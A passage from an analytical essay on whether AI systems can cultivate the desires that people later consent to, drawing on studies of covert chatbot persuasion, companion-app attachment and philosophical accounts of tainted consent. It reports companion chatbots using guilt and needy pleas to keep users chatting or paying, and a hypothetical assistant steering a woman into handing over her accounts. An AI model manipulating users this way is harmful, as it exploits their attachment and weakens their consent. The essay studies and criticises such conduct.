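Desires may change too slowly for a single conversation to reveal it. Kanwal and Tran propose tracking a person's preferences over time and limiting how far a system may move them. At each time *t*, they compare the preferences she would be expected to have with the system to those she would be expected to have under a baseline, such as minimal intervention:

gap(*t*) = distance between her expected preferences with the system and under the baseline

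The gap may never exceed a set maximum, and all the gaps added together may not exceed an "influence budget".

For example, suppose the woman rates her wish to run her own finances from 0 to 10 each month. Without the assistant she would have stayed at 8, but with it her rating falls by half a point a month:

| Month | Her rating | Gap | Sum of gaps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
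| 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 22.5 |

The assistant exceeds a maximum gap of 2 in the fifth month and a budget of 20 in the ninth. Changing her in small steps could get around Pettigrew's discount for selves with very different values, but not this rule, because it compares her with the woman she would have been rather than the woman she was last month.

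However, a lasting gap uses up more of the budget every month, so even a small and welcome change will eventually exhaust it. The rule would also stop the assistant from helping the woman who had asked it to change her, unless the designers chose a baseline that allowed it. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on the context, and suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. But then much of the moral question depends on the choice of baseline.

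They have not tested the proposal, and they leave open how to measure the distance and where to set the limits. Measuring the distance would be difficult because nobody can observe a preference directly, and asking about it can change it. Asking the woman every month whether she still wants to manage her money might make her wonder whether she does. Researchers also can't observe what she would have wanted without the assistant, so they would have to randomly assign many people to a steering assistant, a neutral one or none, and compare the groups' averages. They would also need to follow people for months, ask separately about passing wants, goals and values, and check whether a new desire lasted after the person received accurate information and took a break from the assistant.

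### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

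This is strong evidence against the idea that the effects of covert political argument accumulate. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues that the persuasive power AI has shown in studies has not appeared outside them.

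The experiment is weaker evidence about the savings case because it measured attitudes to a policy, not desires about the participants' own lives. Participants may also have raised the topic so rarely that they heard few of the chatbot's arguments, whereas the woman in the savings case often talked about money. Her assistant also praised her for handing over chores, and an argument about economic policy includes nothing comparable to that praise.

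The effect of a year of conversations can't be calculated by multiplying the effect of one. If every conversation moved people by 13 points and the effects added up, eight conversations would turn a complete opponent of a policy into a complete supporter. The fading that Hackenburg and colleagues found doesn't prove that a daily assistant would have little effect, because the assistant could renew an effect before it wore off. The researchers call for studies of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound these effects. A trial of relationship-seeking AI comes closer to testing whether AI can change desires, but it mainly concerns people's attachment to the AI itself. It is still unknown whether a year with an assistant could make someone stop wanting to run her own affairs.

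## What do users of companion chatbots agree to out of attachment?

Researchers have tested whether a month of conversations with an AI can make people want the AI itself. That desire matters for consent because someone attached to a chatbot may agree to things to keep or please it. There is good evidence that warm, sociable chatbots increase attachment and that users protest when a company takes a chatbot away. The evidence that attachment leads users to pay, confide or accept new terms is much weaker.

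Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer friendship or romance rather than help with tasks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) explains users' bonds with them through attachment theory, which holds that people under stress seek out someone who seems reliable or protective. Unlike most other sources of comfort, these chatbots also prompt people to give care. So a user may agree to something because she needs the chatbot or feels that it needs her.

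### A month with a warmer or colder AI

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of the same AI model, which differed in how hard they tried to build a relationship with the user. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers created the versions by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking, and adding between −1 and +1 times that direction as the model ran. The warmest version joked, professed feelings and took a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and impersonal.

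The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. The main results compare the two warm settings with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| What participants rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first conversation | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth conversation | +4 |
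| How helpful the AI was | no detectable difference |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.34 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over ("separation distress") | +6.04 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure a person gets from something, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may feel a growing urge to play while enjoying it less. In the trial, people found the warm models less engaging as the weeks passed and the cold ones slightly more engaging. Separation distress rose in every group, but faster with the warm models. About 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who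 get a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person will show this pattern. Among people who also discuss personal matters, they estimate one more for every 11.

"Wanting without liking" would overstate this finding. People's liking had faded but not disappeared, since even in the twentieth conversation they found the warm models more engaging than the cold ones. The researchers measured wanting by sadness and stated intentions, but the sadness rose mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the AI, and people can be sad to lose something without craving more of it. The 23 percent also includes anyone whose liking fell and whose sadness rose, even slightly. Nearly twice as many people, 45 percent, came to both like and want the AI more.

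The trial's one behavioural test of attachment gave a mixed result. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either finish at once or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI. About 44 percent said goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than those who didn't. But participants with warm models were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than those with cold ones. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm model and also fairly common with the coldest.

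People initially enjoyed the models' extra warmth and became attached to it, but over the month it produced no discernible gain in their emotional or social health, which the researchers measured with standard questions about depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social contact. The cold groups also talked to an AI, so this result does not show that talking to one is useless.

The effects on attachment were strongest at +0.5, the moderately warm setting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 existing models and put the typical 2025 release at about +0.28. The woman in the savings case could therefore grow attached to the assistant even if it were not a companion app.

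### Staying after saying goodbye

The simplest request a chatbot can make of an attached user is to stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond to farewells. They had a language model pose as a user, exchange a few messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 percent of the replies used guilt, pressure or a teasing hint to delay the user. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, so the technology does not make the behaviour inevitable.

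They then tested such replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. Those who received a neutral farewell stayed for 16 seconds on average, while those who received a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds. Those who received a needier reply, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", stayed for 42 seconds.

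The experiments don't support attachment as the explanation for this. The participants had only just met the chatbot. Curiosity and anger helped explain why they kept writing, but guilt and enjoyment did not. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Over longer relationships, such replies might become more powerful, or users might learn to ignore them.

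Most of these people did not agree to stay, either. Three quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they were leaving, and many were being polite. Someone who says "I'm going" and then answers one more question has not changed her mind about leaving. A company is wrong to count the extra minutes as evidence that she wants to stay.

### Paying and confiding

Paying is closer to consent in the strict sense, since a company would wrong a user by taking her money without her agreement. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps and found that several bring the user's relationship with the companion into the sale. Replika shows the user's companion behind the subscription screen, and the companion reacts happily when the user buys something for it. Paradot told one researcher that it was forming memories, then offered a paid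 upgrade when the researcher clicked to see them. When the researchers told Nomi's companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, it replied that it would miss them deeply.

The researchers followed a script as new users, so they could show how the apps are built but not whether the design makes attached people pay more. However, *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) describes Replika reviewers who saw the chatbot's affection as a lure to buy the premium plan.

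*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence about payment. The researchers surveyed 101 Replika users, who on average felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, though less close than to a close family member. Lifetime subscribers, who pay about $300, felt closer to it than people with monthly or yearly plans did. But the researchers recruited these users from Reddit forums for Replika enthusiasts and had not planned this comparison. Paying could also have made subscribers feel closer, since Festinger's theory of dissonance would predict that someone who has spent $300 on a companion will find reasons to value it.

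Even if attachment does make people pay, it does not by itself make their agreement defective. People buy train tickets to see friends they are attached to, and the railway does nothing wrong by selling them. Companion apps differ because the company that sets the price also controls the companion the user is afraid to lose. In a second survey, Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing a favourite brand or game character, though less than losing a pet. In Zablocki's terms, this expected grief raises their exit costs.

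A user who confides in a companion also permits the company that runs it to receive the secret. In Kirk's trial, warm models made people slightly more comfortable about sharing personal thoughts. Warmth caused this increase, but perhaps not through attachment, since it could have raised attachment and comfort separately. Comfort was already high in every group, averaging 68 out of 100, and talking about personal matters raised it more than warmth did. The researchers asked how comfortable people felt but did not measure what they revealed.

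Companion apps also encourage users to confide in them. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika's companions keep a "diary", and some entries seem designed to get users to disclose more. They also report that the companies behind Linky and Nomi said they could use data for "any purpose". But a user who tells her companion about her divorce has not obviously agreed to every later use of the story, even if she feels nothing for the companion.

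Kirk and colleagues ran tasks that could provide much more direct evidence of what users agree to out of attachment. Each week, participants discussed with the AI whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity and whether they were willing to continue with the study. The researchers reserved those results for a separate paper. If people who had a warm model agreed to more, and those who had grown most attached agreed to the most, the link between attachment and agreement would no longer be just an inference.

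### When the company changes the companion

Attached users might also put up with worse terms to avoid losing the companion. Four of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined had terms of service that allowed the company to change them immediately and without notice. A user who keeps using the app after an unannounced change has not agreed to the new terms in any ordinary sense, since nobody told her about them. This doesn't show whether attached users are more likely to accept a change they do know about, and the best-known cases suggest that attachment can make people fight it.

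In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexually inappropriate content. Replika's maker, Luka, responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now replied "let's change the subject". De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums and found that negative posts rose from about 23 to about 141 a day. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to their old companions.

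Sadness was the most common emotion in the posts after the change, but not significantly more common than anger, fear or surprise. Some of these users were grieving, and others were customers who had lost a feature they had paid for. They had not accepted the change, and their protest probably helped reverse it.

Something similar happened to ChatGPT users in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts that used the protest hashtag #keep4o. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, and about 13 percent mentioned depending on it for work. Many users also objected that OpenAI had taken the choice away from them. OpenAI made GPT-4o available again within days.

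OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and the protest continued. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Besides the value of a long relationship, people gave reasons for protesting such as the inadequacy of the replacement and how the company had made its decisions.

These posts are the clearest evidence that attachment leads people to act on a chatbot's behalf, because some users gave attachment as their reason. But 381 accounts wrote all the posts in Lai's sample, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement. That may have happened here, although nobody has shown that GPT-4o encouraged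 anyone to campaign. The campaigners were opposing OpenAI, so this is a poor example of a firm profiting from a desire it created.

### Do users know what they are choosing?

Many users would deny that their agreement is suspect. They know they are talking to software, they enjoy it, and they think it helps them. Discounting their choices because they care about a chatbot could be as insulting as telling a religious woman that her faith is not her own.

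There is evidence for this view. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues cite surveys in which Replika users reported less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts. They also cite an earlier study by De Freitas and others, in which people talked to an AI companion every day for a week, with causal evidence that companions reduce loneliness. The surveys are weaker evidence because people who get nothing from an app tend to leave it. The earlier study does not conflict with Kirk's trial, because company of any kind may relieve loneliness even if extra warmth adds nothing.

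Participants in the trial did not seem badly deceived either. On average, they still saw their AI as more of a tool than a friend, and most did not believe AI is conscious. About 93 percent said they had enjoyed the study. But the warm models moved people about 14 points towards "friend" on a 100-point scale and made them somewhat more inclined to think AI is conscious. So someone can knowingly start such a relationship and understand it differently a month later.

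Knowing that a companion is software may not protect a user from its influence. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a post by a Replika user who knew that the companion was a program but still felt responsible for it and worried about what would happen to it if they could no longer talk to it. This influence is not covert by Colburn's test. The user's care for the companion might be sincere and their own, and still give the company a way to keep them subscribing.

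Knox and colleagues also distinguish serving a user's immediate desires from serving her higher-order ones. On this view, a user whose companion pleads with her to stay has a complaint if she wants to be less attached, but may not if she is happy to be attached. This respects users' choices better than a general suspicion of attachment. Applying the distinction would need care, because a companion could influence how its user feels about being attached.

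Overriding people for their own good has drawbacks too. Wu notes that from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. OpenAI had reason to worry about some of these users, but the switching became another of the protesters' grievances.

### What the rules protect

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, the laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the rest take effect in 2027. The laws differ in detail, but most of their provisions concern telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to users in crisis, and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

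Disclosure rules are meant to protect users from mistaken beliefs about what they are talking to. They help a user who thinks a person is writing to her, but not the Replika user who worried about the companion despite knowing it was a chatbot.

The newest laws mostly protect children. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. It requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stricter law on 28 October, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe" companion feature for users under 18, and the state can seek damages or have a chatbot shut down (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Companies will have to check users' ages by more than one method, at least one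 of which must not depend on government identification (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

New York's law comes closest to recognising that attachment can affect what people agree to. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, writes that the restricted features include simulated emotions, flattery and the use of something a child confided the day before. He also describes a memo in which the bill's sponsor objected to chatbots that act sad when young users set them aside, because this exploits the users' attachment and makes them feel too guilty to leave. Lawmakers were therefore concerned that attachment could make children comply, at least by staying in a conversation. The law bans the features and penalises the developer, so, as with an age of consent, a court doesn't have to decide whether a particular child's wish to stay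 was really her own.

Adults get less protection. Italy later fined Replika's maker €5 million. Rauh and colleagues compare the failings behind the fine to the unclear privacy terms they found in other apps. These are problems of information and legal basis, not attachment. They also note that the EU's AI Act prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and ask whether the designs they found might qualify. If regulators decided that they did, the Act would protect adults too, but again because of the company's conduct rather than the user's attachment. In October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Deception is an ordinary reason to doubt consent, but adults could be just as attached without being deceived.

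None of these measures in Italy, the European Union or the American states sets a test for whether an adult's attachment weakens her agreement to pay, confide or accept new terms. There are practical reasons for this. A court would struggle to measure attachment, and a company could not know which of its customers' agreements it could rely on. A rule about conduct is easier to follow. Applied to adults, New York's approach might stop the assistant in the savings case from acting hurt when the woman hesitates to hand over her accounts. It would not help if she had grown so fond of the assistant over the year that she wanted to please it unprompted.

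## Can agreement from cultivated desires license an AI's actions?

Laws on companion chatbots mostly restrict particular features. Some AI safety researchers want a more general protection, in which an AI system stays out of people's bodies, homes and bank accounts unless they consent. That protection could fail if the system can change what people want to consent to.

### Asking permission before crossing a boundary

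In *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022) argues that boundaries are a better foundation for AI safety than preferences. He uses "boundary" to mean a rough causal separation between two regions. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* lists his examples, including a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a computer network's firewall. Observers can often detect a boundary by measuring how much information crosses it, but they have to infer preferences from behaviour.

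Critch would like AI systems to act like an electrician, who may carry out the repairs a homeowner has agreed to but may not hack the thermostat to send emails from the owner's account. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, the AI safety researcher known as davidad points out that people also need a way to open their boundaries. For example, a patient may want a surgeon to cut out a tumour, and a system that protected her skin regardless of her wishes would stop the operation.

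Suppose a rule forbids an assistant from moving users' money without their agreement. Of 1,000 people who prefer to manage their own savings, 50 might agree if the assistant asked them in January. If it steers them for a year and 600 agree in December, it has still obeyed the rule, but the rule now prevents 400 transfers instead of 950. The rule limits the assistant only to the extent that the assistant can't change what people want.

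This can happen without anyone intending it. *Consent across power differentials* gives the example of a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in each setting. The babysitter has already influenced any sign of the child's wishes she decides to respect, because she chose the setting. An assistant that could predict its user equally well would raise the same problem, even if its developers cared only about respecting the user.

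Critch calls letting someone change one's preferences "a kind of boundary opening". On that view, the company in the savings case crossed a boundary long before it touched the woman's money. But he doesn't think people should keep this boundary closed, because they get along partly by coming to want what those around them want. He also notes that preferences have no equivalent of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs from evidence. It is hard to see where such a rule could come from, except from the preferences people already have.

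### Is her present wish enough?

Perhaps the woman's agreement in December permits the transfer simply because she wants it, understands it and is free to refuse. The money is hers, and nobody else has a better claim to decide what happens to it. Where her desire came from may not matter, just as a shopkeeper can sell a customer a piano without asking who taught him to love the instrument.

Under this answer, the boundary rule fails exactly where people need it. Requiring her agreement offers her little protection if the company can spend the year producing it.

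A defender can reply that, as with the father who was pressured into adopting, her agreement can settle what happens from now on without excusing what came before. This reply respects her as someone who can decide, but it implies that she has no complaint about the transfer itself. If she discovered the following spring that the company had set out to make her doubt herself, she would probably feel wronged by the loss of her accounts as well as by the conversations, and both complaints seem fair.

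### Does a bad history void her consent?

At the other extreme, one could say that her consent counts for nothing because of how the company produced her desire. This would restore the force of the boundary rule, because the company would gain no permission by steering her. Enoch and Pettigrew instead think a bad history weakens consent by degrees.

But if her agreement to delegate is void, it is void towards everyone. If she took her savings to an honest bank that had never heard of the assistant, the bank would be managing her money without permission, and so would any other manager she hired. It seems strange to treat the victim this way, since the steering would then have taken away her power to delegate as well as her wish not to.

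This answer also casts doubt on agreement in ordinary life, because parents, teachers and friends shape desires too. The philosopher Agnes Callard's work on aspiration helps show what is good about much of this influence. An aspirant is trying to acquire a value she doesn't yet have, like a student who doesn't enjoy classical music but senses something valuable in it and signs up for a course.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, asks how anyone can do this. If the student's new values are continuous with her old ones, she hasn't really changed. If they aren't, it is hard to see how the change could be her own doing. Callard's answer is that the student already has a partial grasp of the value, and acts for reasons that she will understand fully only later. Teachers can help her, but learning to value something is "not work someone can do for or to you", in a phrase that Lang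 (2025) quotes in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*

The woman who asked the assistant to help her let go of her accounts was a modest kind of aspirant. She had glimpsed a calmer life and was trying to learn how to live it, which is close to Elster's character planning, but with a helper. When the company steered her, she wasn't trying to learn anything and didn't know it was steering her.

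Still, much good influence doesn't involve aspiration. A toddler doesn't yet see the value of sharing when her parents start teaching it. Her case differs from that of an adult with an established wish, because she has to get her values from somebody and has few settled ones to displace. But adults also change without aspiring. A man may take up cycling because all his new colleagues cycle, and his agreement to enter a race is still valid. So aspiration can explain why some shaping is harmless, but its absence doesn't by itself void consent.

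### Could an AI adviser be a good teacher?

Lang thinks an AI adviser could help people aspire. It would keep one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to become, and give advice meant to narrow the gap.

The adviser would face what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. Suppose a generous host offers meat to a vegetarian user, and she tells the adviser that she no longer identifies with the vegetarian it describes. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may really have changed, or she may be making excuses. Holding her to her old values could stop her from growing, but accepting whatever she says could indulge every lapse.

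Lang proposes that the adviser and the user work this out together, each giving the other reasons. A change that is abrupt, large and poorly explained would need a stronger justification than a small one. Lang expects this "co-reasoning" to protect users from value hijacking, in which the adviser takes over their values.

It would protect them less well against slow steering. The three explanations for the vegetarian's remark don't include the possibility that the adviser caused the change. The woman in the savings case changed over a year, so no single step would call for much justification. If the assistant asked her in December why she had changed, she could sensibly answer that she makes mistakes with money and enjoys her free evenings, but the assistant supplied some of those reasons.

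Lang does discuss the adviser's own influence, as the Interference Problem. A user who thinks the adviser knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false claim about her values and then make it true by living up to it. Lang suggests that advisers influence people cautiously by default, for instance by sticking to plain factual answers, and let users choose something stronger. Lang adds that advertisers and friends influence people all the time, whereas the adviser's influence would start from the user's own commitments and stay under her oversight. This is a good defence of the assistant that the woman asked for help, but not of the company that steered her, because she couldn't oversee an influence she didn't know about.

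### Can consent hold towards a bank but not towards the company?

An account of coercion suggests how to protect the woman from the company without taking away her power to deal with anyone else. In *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, Enoch (2024) describes a man whom a thug threatens to beat up. If the man pays the thug to leave him alone, the thug has no right to the money, but if he hires a bodyguard, the bodyguard has a right to the fee, even though the man pays because of the same threat in both cases.

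Enoch explains the difference by arguing that people always consent to one thing *rather than* another. The man agrees to pay the thug rather than be beaten, but he never agrees to pay rather than keep his money and be safe. Which contrast matters depends on what he is entitled to, and from whom. He has a right against the thug to keep his money and be safe, so his agreement gives the thug no claim. But he has no right against the bodyguard that the thug leave him alone, so the bodyguard may treat the threat as part of the circumstances, like a natural disaster. This changes if the bodyguard is working with the thug, which he can do to varying degrees.

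In the savings case, the woman agrees in December to hand over her accounts rather than keep managing them with the low opinion of her abilities that the assistant has encouraged. Her agreement doesn't cover handing them over rather than managing them with a fair picture of her record, which the company owed her because she was relying on its assistant for help. It therefore doesn't permit the company to take over. An unconnected bank may accept her as a customer because it did nothing to distort that picture. A bank that pays the company for every referral is more like a bodyguard who works with the thug.

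This is only an analogy, since Enoch sets shaped desires aside in that paper, and it fails in an important way because the company changed the woman's preferences, while the thug doesn't change the man's. Both before and after the threat, the man would rather pay than be beaten, and would rather be left alone than either. If someone now offers the woman the option she was missing, with a fair account of her record, she may say that she would still rather let the assistant manage the money. She would then have consented to that over the missing option, which is the contrast that mattered.

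The answer holds only if we add the principle that someone who has wrongfully produced a desire may not rely on it as permission. The landlord who cites his tenants' indifference to the cold violates a similar principle. The added principle is plausible, but Enoch's account of coercion doesn't provide it.

His theory of tainted preferences also suggests a different conclusion. Under that theory, a friend who innocently accepts instruments from a misled musician may get a permission with less than full force, so the innocent bank's permission should be weaker too. Perhaps the steering weakens the woman's consent slightly towards everyone and greatly towards the company.

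The principle works well in cases involving parents. A mother who raised her son to be generous may accept his help in her old age, because teaching him generosity did not wrong him. If she raised him to feel worthless whenever he kept any of his wages, she should not take his wages, although a charity that knew nothing about his childhood could accept his donation.

The hardest objection is that it is disrespectful to refuse what someone wants now. Suppose the company tells the woman everything, and she replies that she knows what it did and wants the assistant to manage her money anyway. If the company declines, it seems to dismiss her word. But a lawyer can turn down a large gift from a client he has advised for years because he is badly placed to rely on her wish, without implying that she is incompetent. The woman may also be able to get the same service elsewhere. If she can't, refusing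 her does her much more harm, and it might be better for the company to accept after she has had independent advice, on terms that let her take the accounts back easily.

### Could she have agreed beforehand to being changed?

If changing someone's preferences crosses a boundary, the assistant could ask permission in January. The woman who wanted to worry less about money in effect gave that permission, but as with the electrician, it covered only a particular job. She wanted to become someone who could leave money matters to others, who could include her sister or a bank. Her request allowed the assistant to help change her attitude, but the assistant still needed her agreement in December before taking over the accounts. Teaching her to trust only the assistant would have gone beyond what she asked for.

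The assistant may also have cultivated the request. If it spent the autumn persuading her that anxious people should let an AI change them, her January permission is as doubtful as her December one, and an earlier permission to influence the January one would raise the same doubt. We could stop this regress by going back to the day she first opened the app, before the assistant had influenced her. But she knew least about the assistant then, so she was least able to foresee what she was agreeing to. A later agreement would be better informed, but the assistant would have had more time to shape it.

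Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, describe a similar problem with personal data. A voice actor who lets a company use recordings for audiobooks can't foresee everything a speech model might later say in that voice. Withdrawing consent may not help much either, since it is very hard to remove the recordings' influence from a trained model. Withdrawal is difficult in another way with desires, because the woman will withdraw her permission only if she wants to, and the change she permitted may stop her wanting to. Lang concedes that it could be quite difficult to forecast how a personalised adviser would behave and influence its user.

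Yet we can't demand complete foresight. The student in the music course doesn't know what she will come to love, and her enrolment is all the permission her teacher needs. But every week she can notice what is happening and drop out, while she can still judge the course partly by her old standards. *Consent across power differentials* likewise argues that respecting people includes giving them room to change their minds and to realise things they could not have anticipated. A box that a user ticked once, a year earlier, gives her no such room, but an assistant could provide some by regularly telling her how her requests have changed and asking whether she wants to continue.

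The company that steered the woman in the savings case might say that she would have agreed if asked. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, accepts that hypothetical consent sometimes matters, as when doctors give blood to an unconscious patient who would have wanted it. But he argues that it can serve only nonalienation, by showing that an act fits a person's deep commitments. It can't serve sovereignty, because the person hasn't had the last word. The woman in the savings case was conscious all year, so the company could have asked her.

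### Intention, benefit or mere causation?

Any view that makes exceptions for good influence has to explain what makes other influence bad. Causing another person's desire isn't enough to make the influence bad. Suppose the woman picks up a friend's relaxed attitude to money, and the friend later offers to do her accounts. If she agrees, the friend may do them, despite having helped to cause her wish to hand them over.

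Intending to cultivate the desire isn't enough either, since a good maths teacher intends her pupils to love maths. Nor is it enough that the persuader benefits. A piano teacher who teaches a pupil to love the piano can go on selling him lessons, and it would hardly matter if she had her income in mind from the start.

She would be more like the company if she dwelt on his wrong notes until he believed he could never practise alone. This suggests the method matters most. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) distinguish rationally persuasive AI, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulative AI, which exploits people's biases or misrepresents information. The company's assistant was manipulative by this standard, because it misrepresented the woman's record by selecting truths one-sidedly. A charity that sincerely believed people should delegate their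 finances, and earned nothing from it, would have wronged her by using the same method. Still, an adviser's stake in the outcome is a good reason to suspect it and look more closely at its methods.

The case is harder to judge if nobody steered her. The assistant may never have argued that she should stop deciding for herself, so distinguishing between kinds of persuasion doesn't help much.

Another of Enoch's cases is more useful here. The thug orders the man to pay a bystander. If the bystander doesn't know about the threat, Enoch thinks the payment is valid, although the bystander should return the money if the man comes back and explains. If the bystander does know, he owes it to the man to hold the money only until the danger has passed.

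Similarly, developers who have no reason to suspect that their assistant weakens people's wish to decide for themselves might accept the woman's agreement in good faith. Once they have evidence of the effect, they should accept her agreement only provisionally and make it easy for her to take her accounts back. They have more responsibility than the bystander because their product changed her and they could have checked for such effects. What they knew or should have known therefore seems to matter more than what they intended.

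### The verdicts on the savings case

Each answer gives a verdict on whether the assistant may take over the woman's accounts when she agrees in December:

| | She asked for the change | The company steered her | Nobody steered her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her present endorsement is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tainted history voids consent | Yes | No, and no other manager may either | Yes, if only wrongdoing taints a desire |
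| Consent may fail towards the cultivator alone | Yes | No, but an unconnected bank may | Yes, but only provisionally once the developers should know of the effect |
| She must have agreed to the shaping beforehand | Yes, if the assistant kept to what she asked for | No | No |

The verdicts agree about the woman who asked for help, assuming that the assistant did only what she wanted. They differ most in the case where nobody steered her. A strict requirement of prior agreement gives the least believable result in that case, because friends constantly change one another without asking. Limiting the requirement to AI systems that talk to people every day and adapt to each of them may be sensible for product design, but anyone defending that limit would have to explain why unplanned influence from software is worse than the same influence from a friend.

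The view that consent may be invalid towards whoever cultivated the desires, yet valid towards others, gives the most plausible verdicts overall. On this view, the company cannot rely on the woman's consent, while she remains free to deal with a bank. However, reaching these verdicts requires a separate judgement about which ways of shaping desires are wrongful, and people who disagree about that will disagree about her consent.

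### May anyone else stop her?

Even where the company may not rely on her agreement, that doesn't entitle anyone else to stop her from handing over her money. Her sister may tell her what the company did, and her bank may offer her an independent adviser. If either of them froze her accounts because of how the company had shaped her wish, they would be taking control of her money without any agreement from her. An AI system built to guard her boundaries would make the same mistake if it blocked every transfer it traced to someone's influence, like davidad's overzealous protector, which stops the surgeon even though the patient wants the operation.

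A regulator could forbid the company to accept her accounts. The rule would restrict the company, and she could still give the accounts to anyone else, but it would take away the option she most wants. It is easiest to justify when she has good substitutes and officials can apply it by looking at what the company did, without judging whether her desire is really her own. If only one assistant were any good at managing money, the ban would come close to making the decision for her.

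The company also has to correct its mistake carefully. Suppose it took over the accounts in December and realises in March that it should not have relied on her agreement. If it simply hands them back, she may no longer know how to run them. In the compilation of writing on boundaries, a commenter imagines an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can't manage without it, and then stops, which would be terrible even though it violates no boundary. The company should offer to return the accounts and help her learn to manage them again. If she declines after independent advice, it could continue on terms that she can end at any time.
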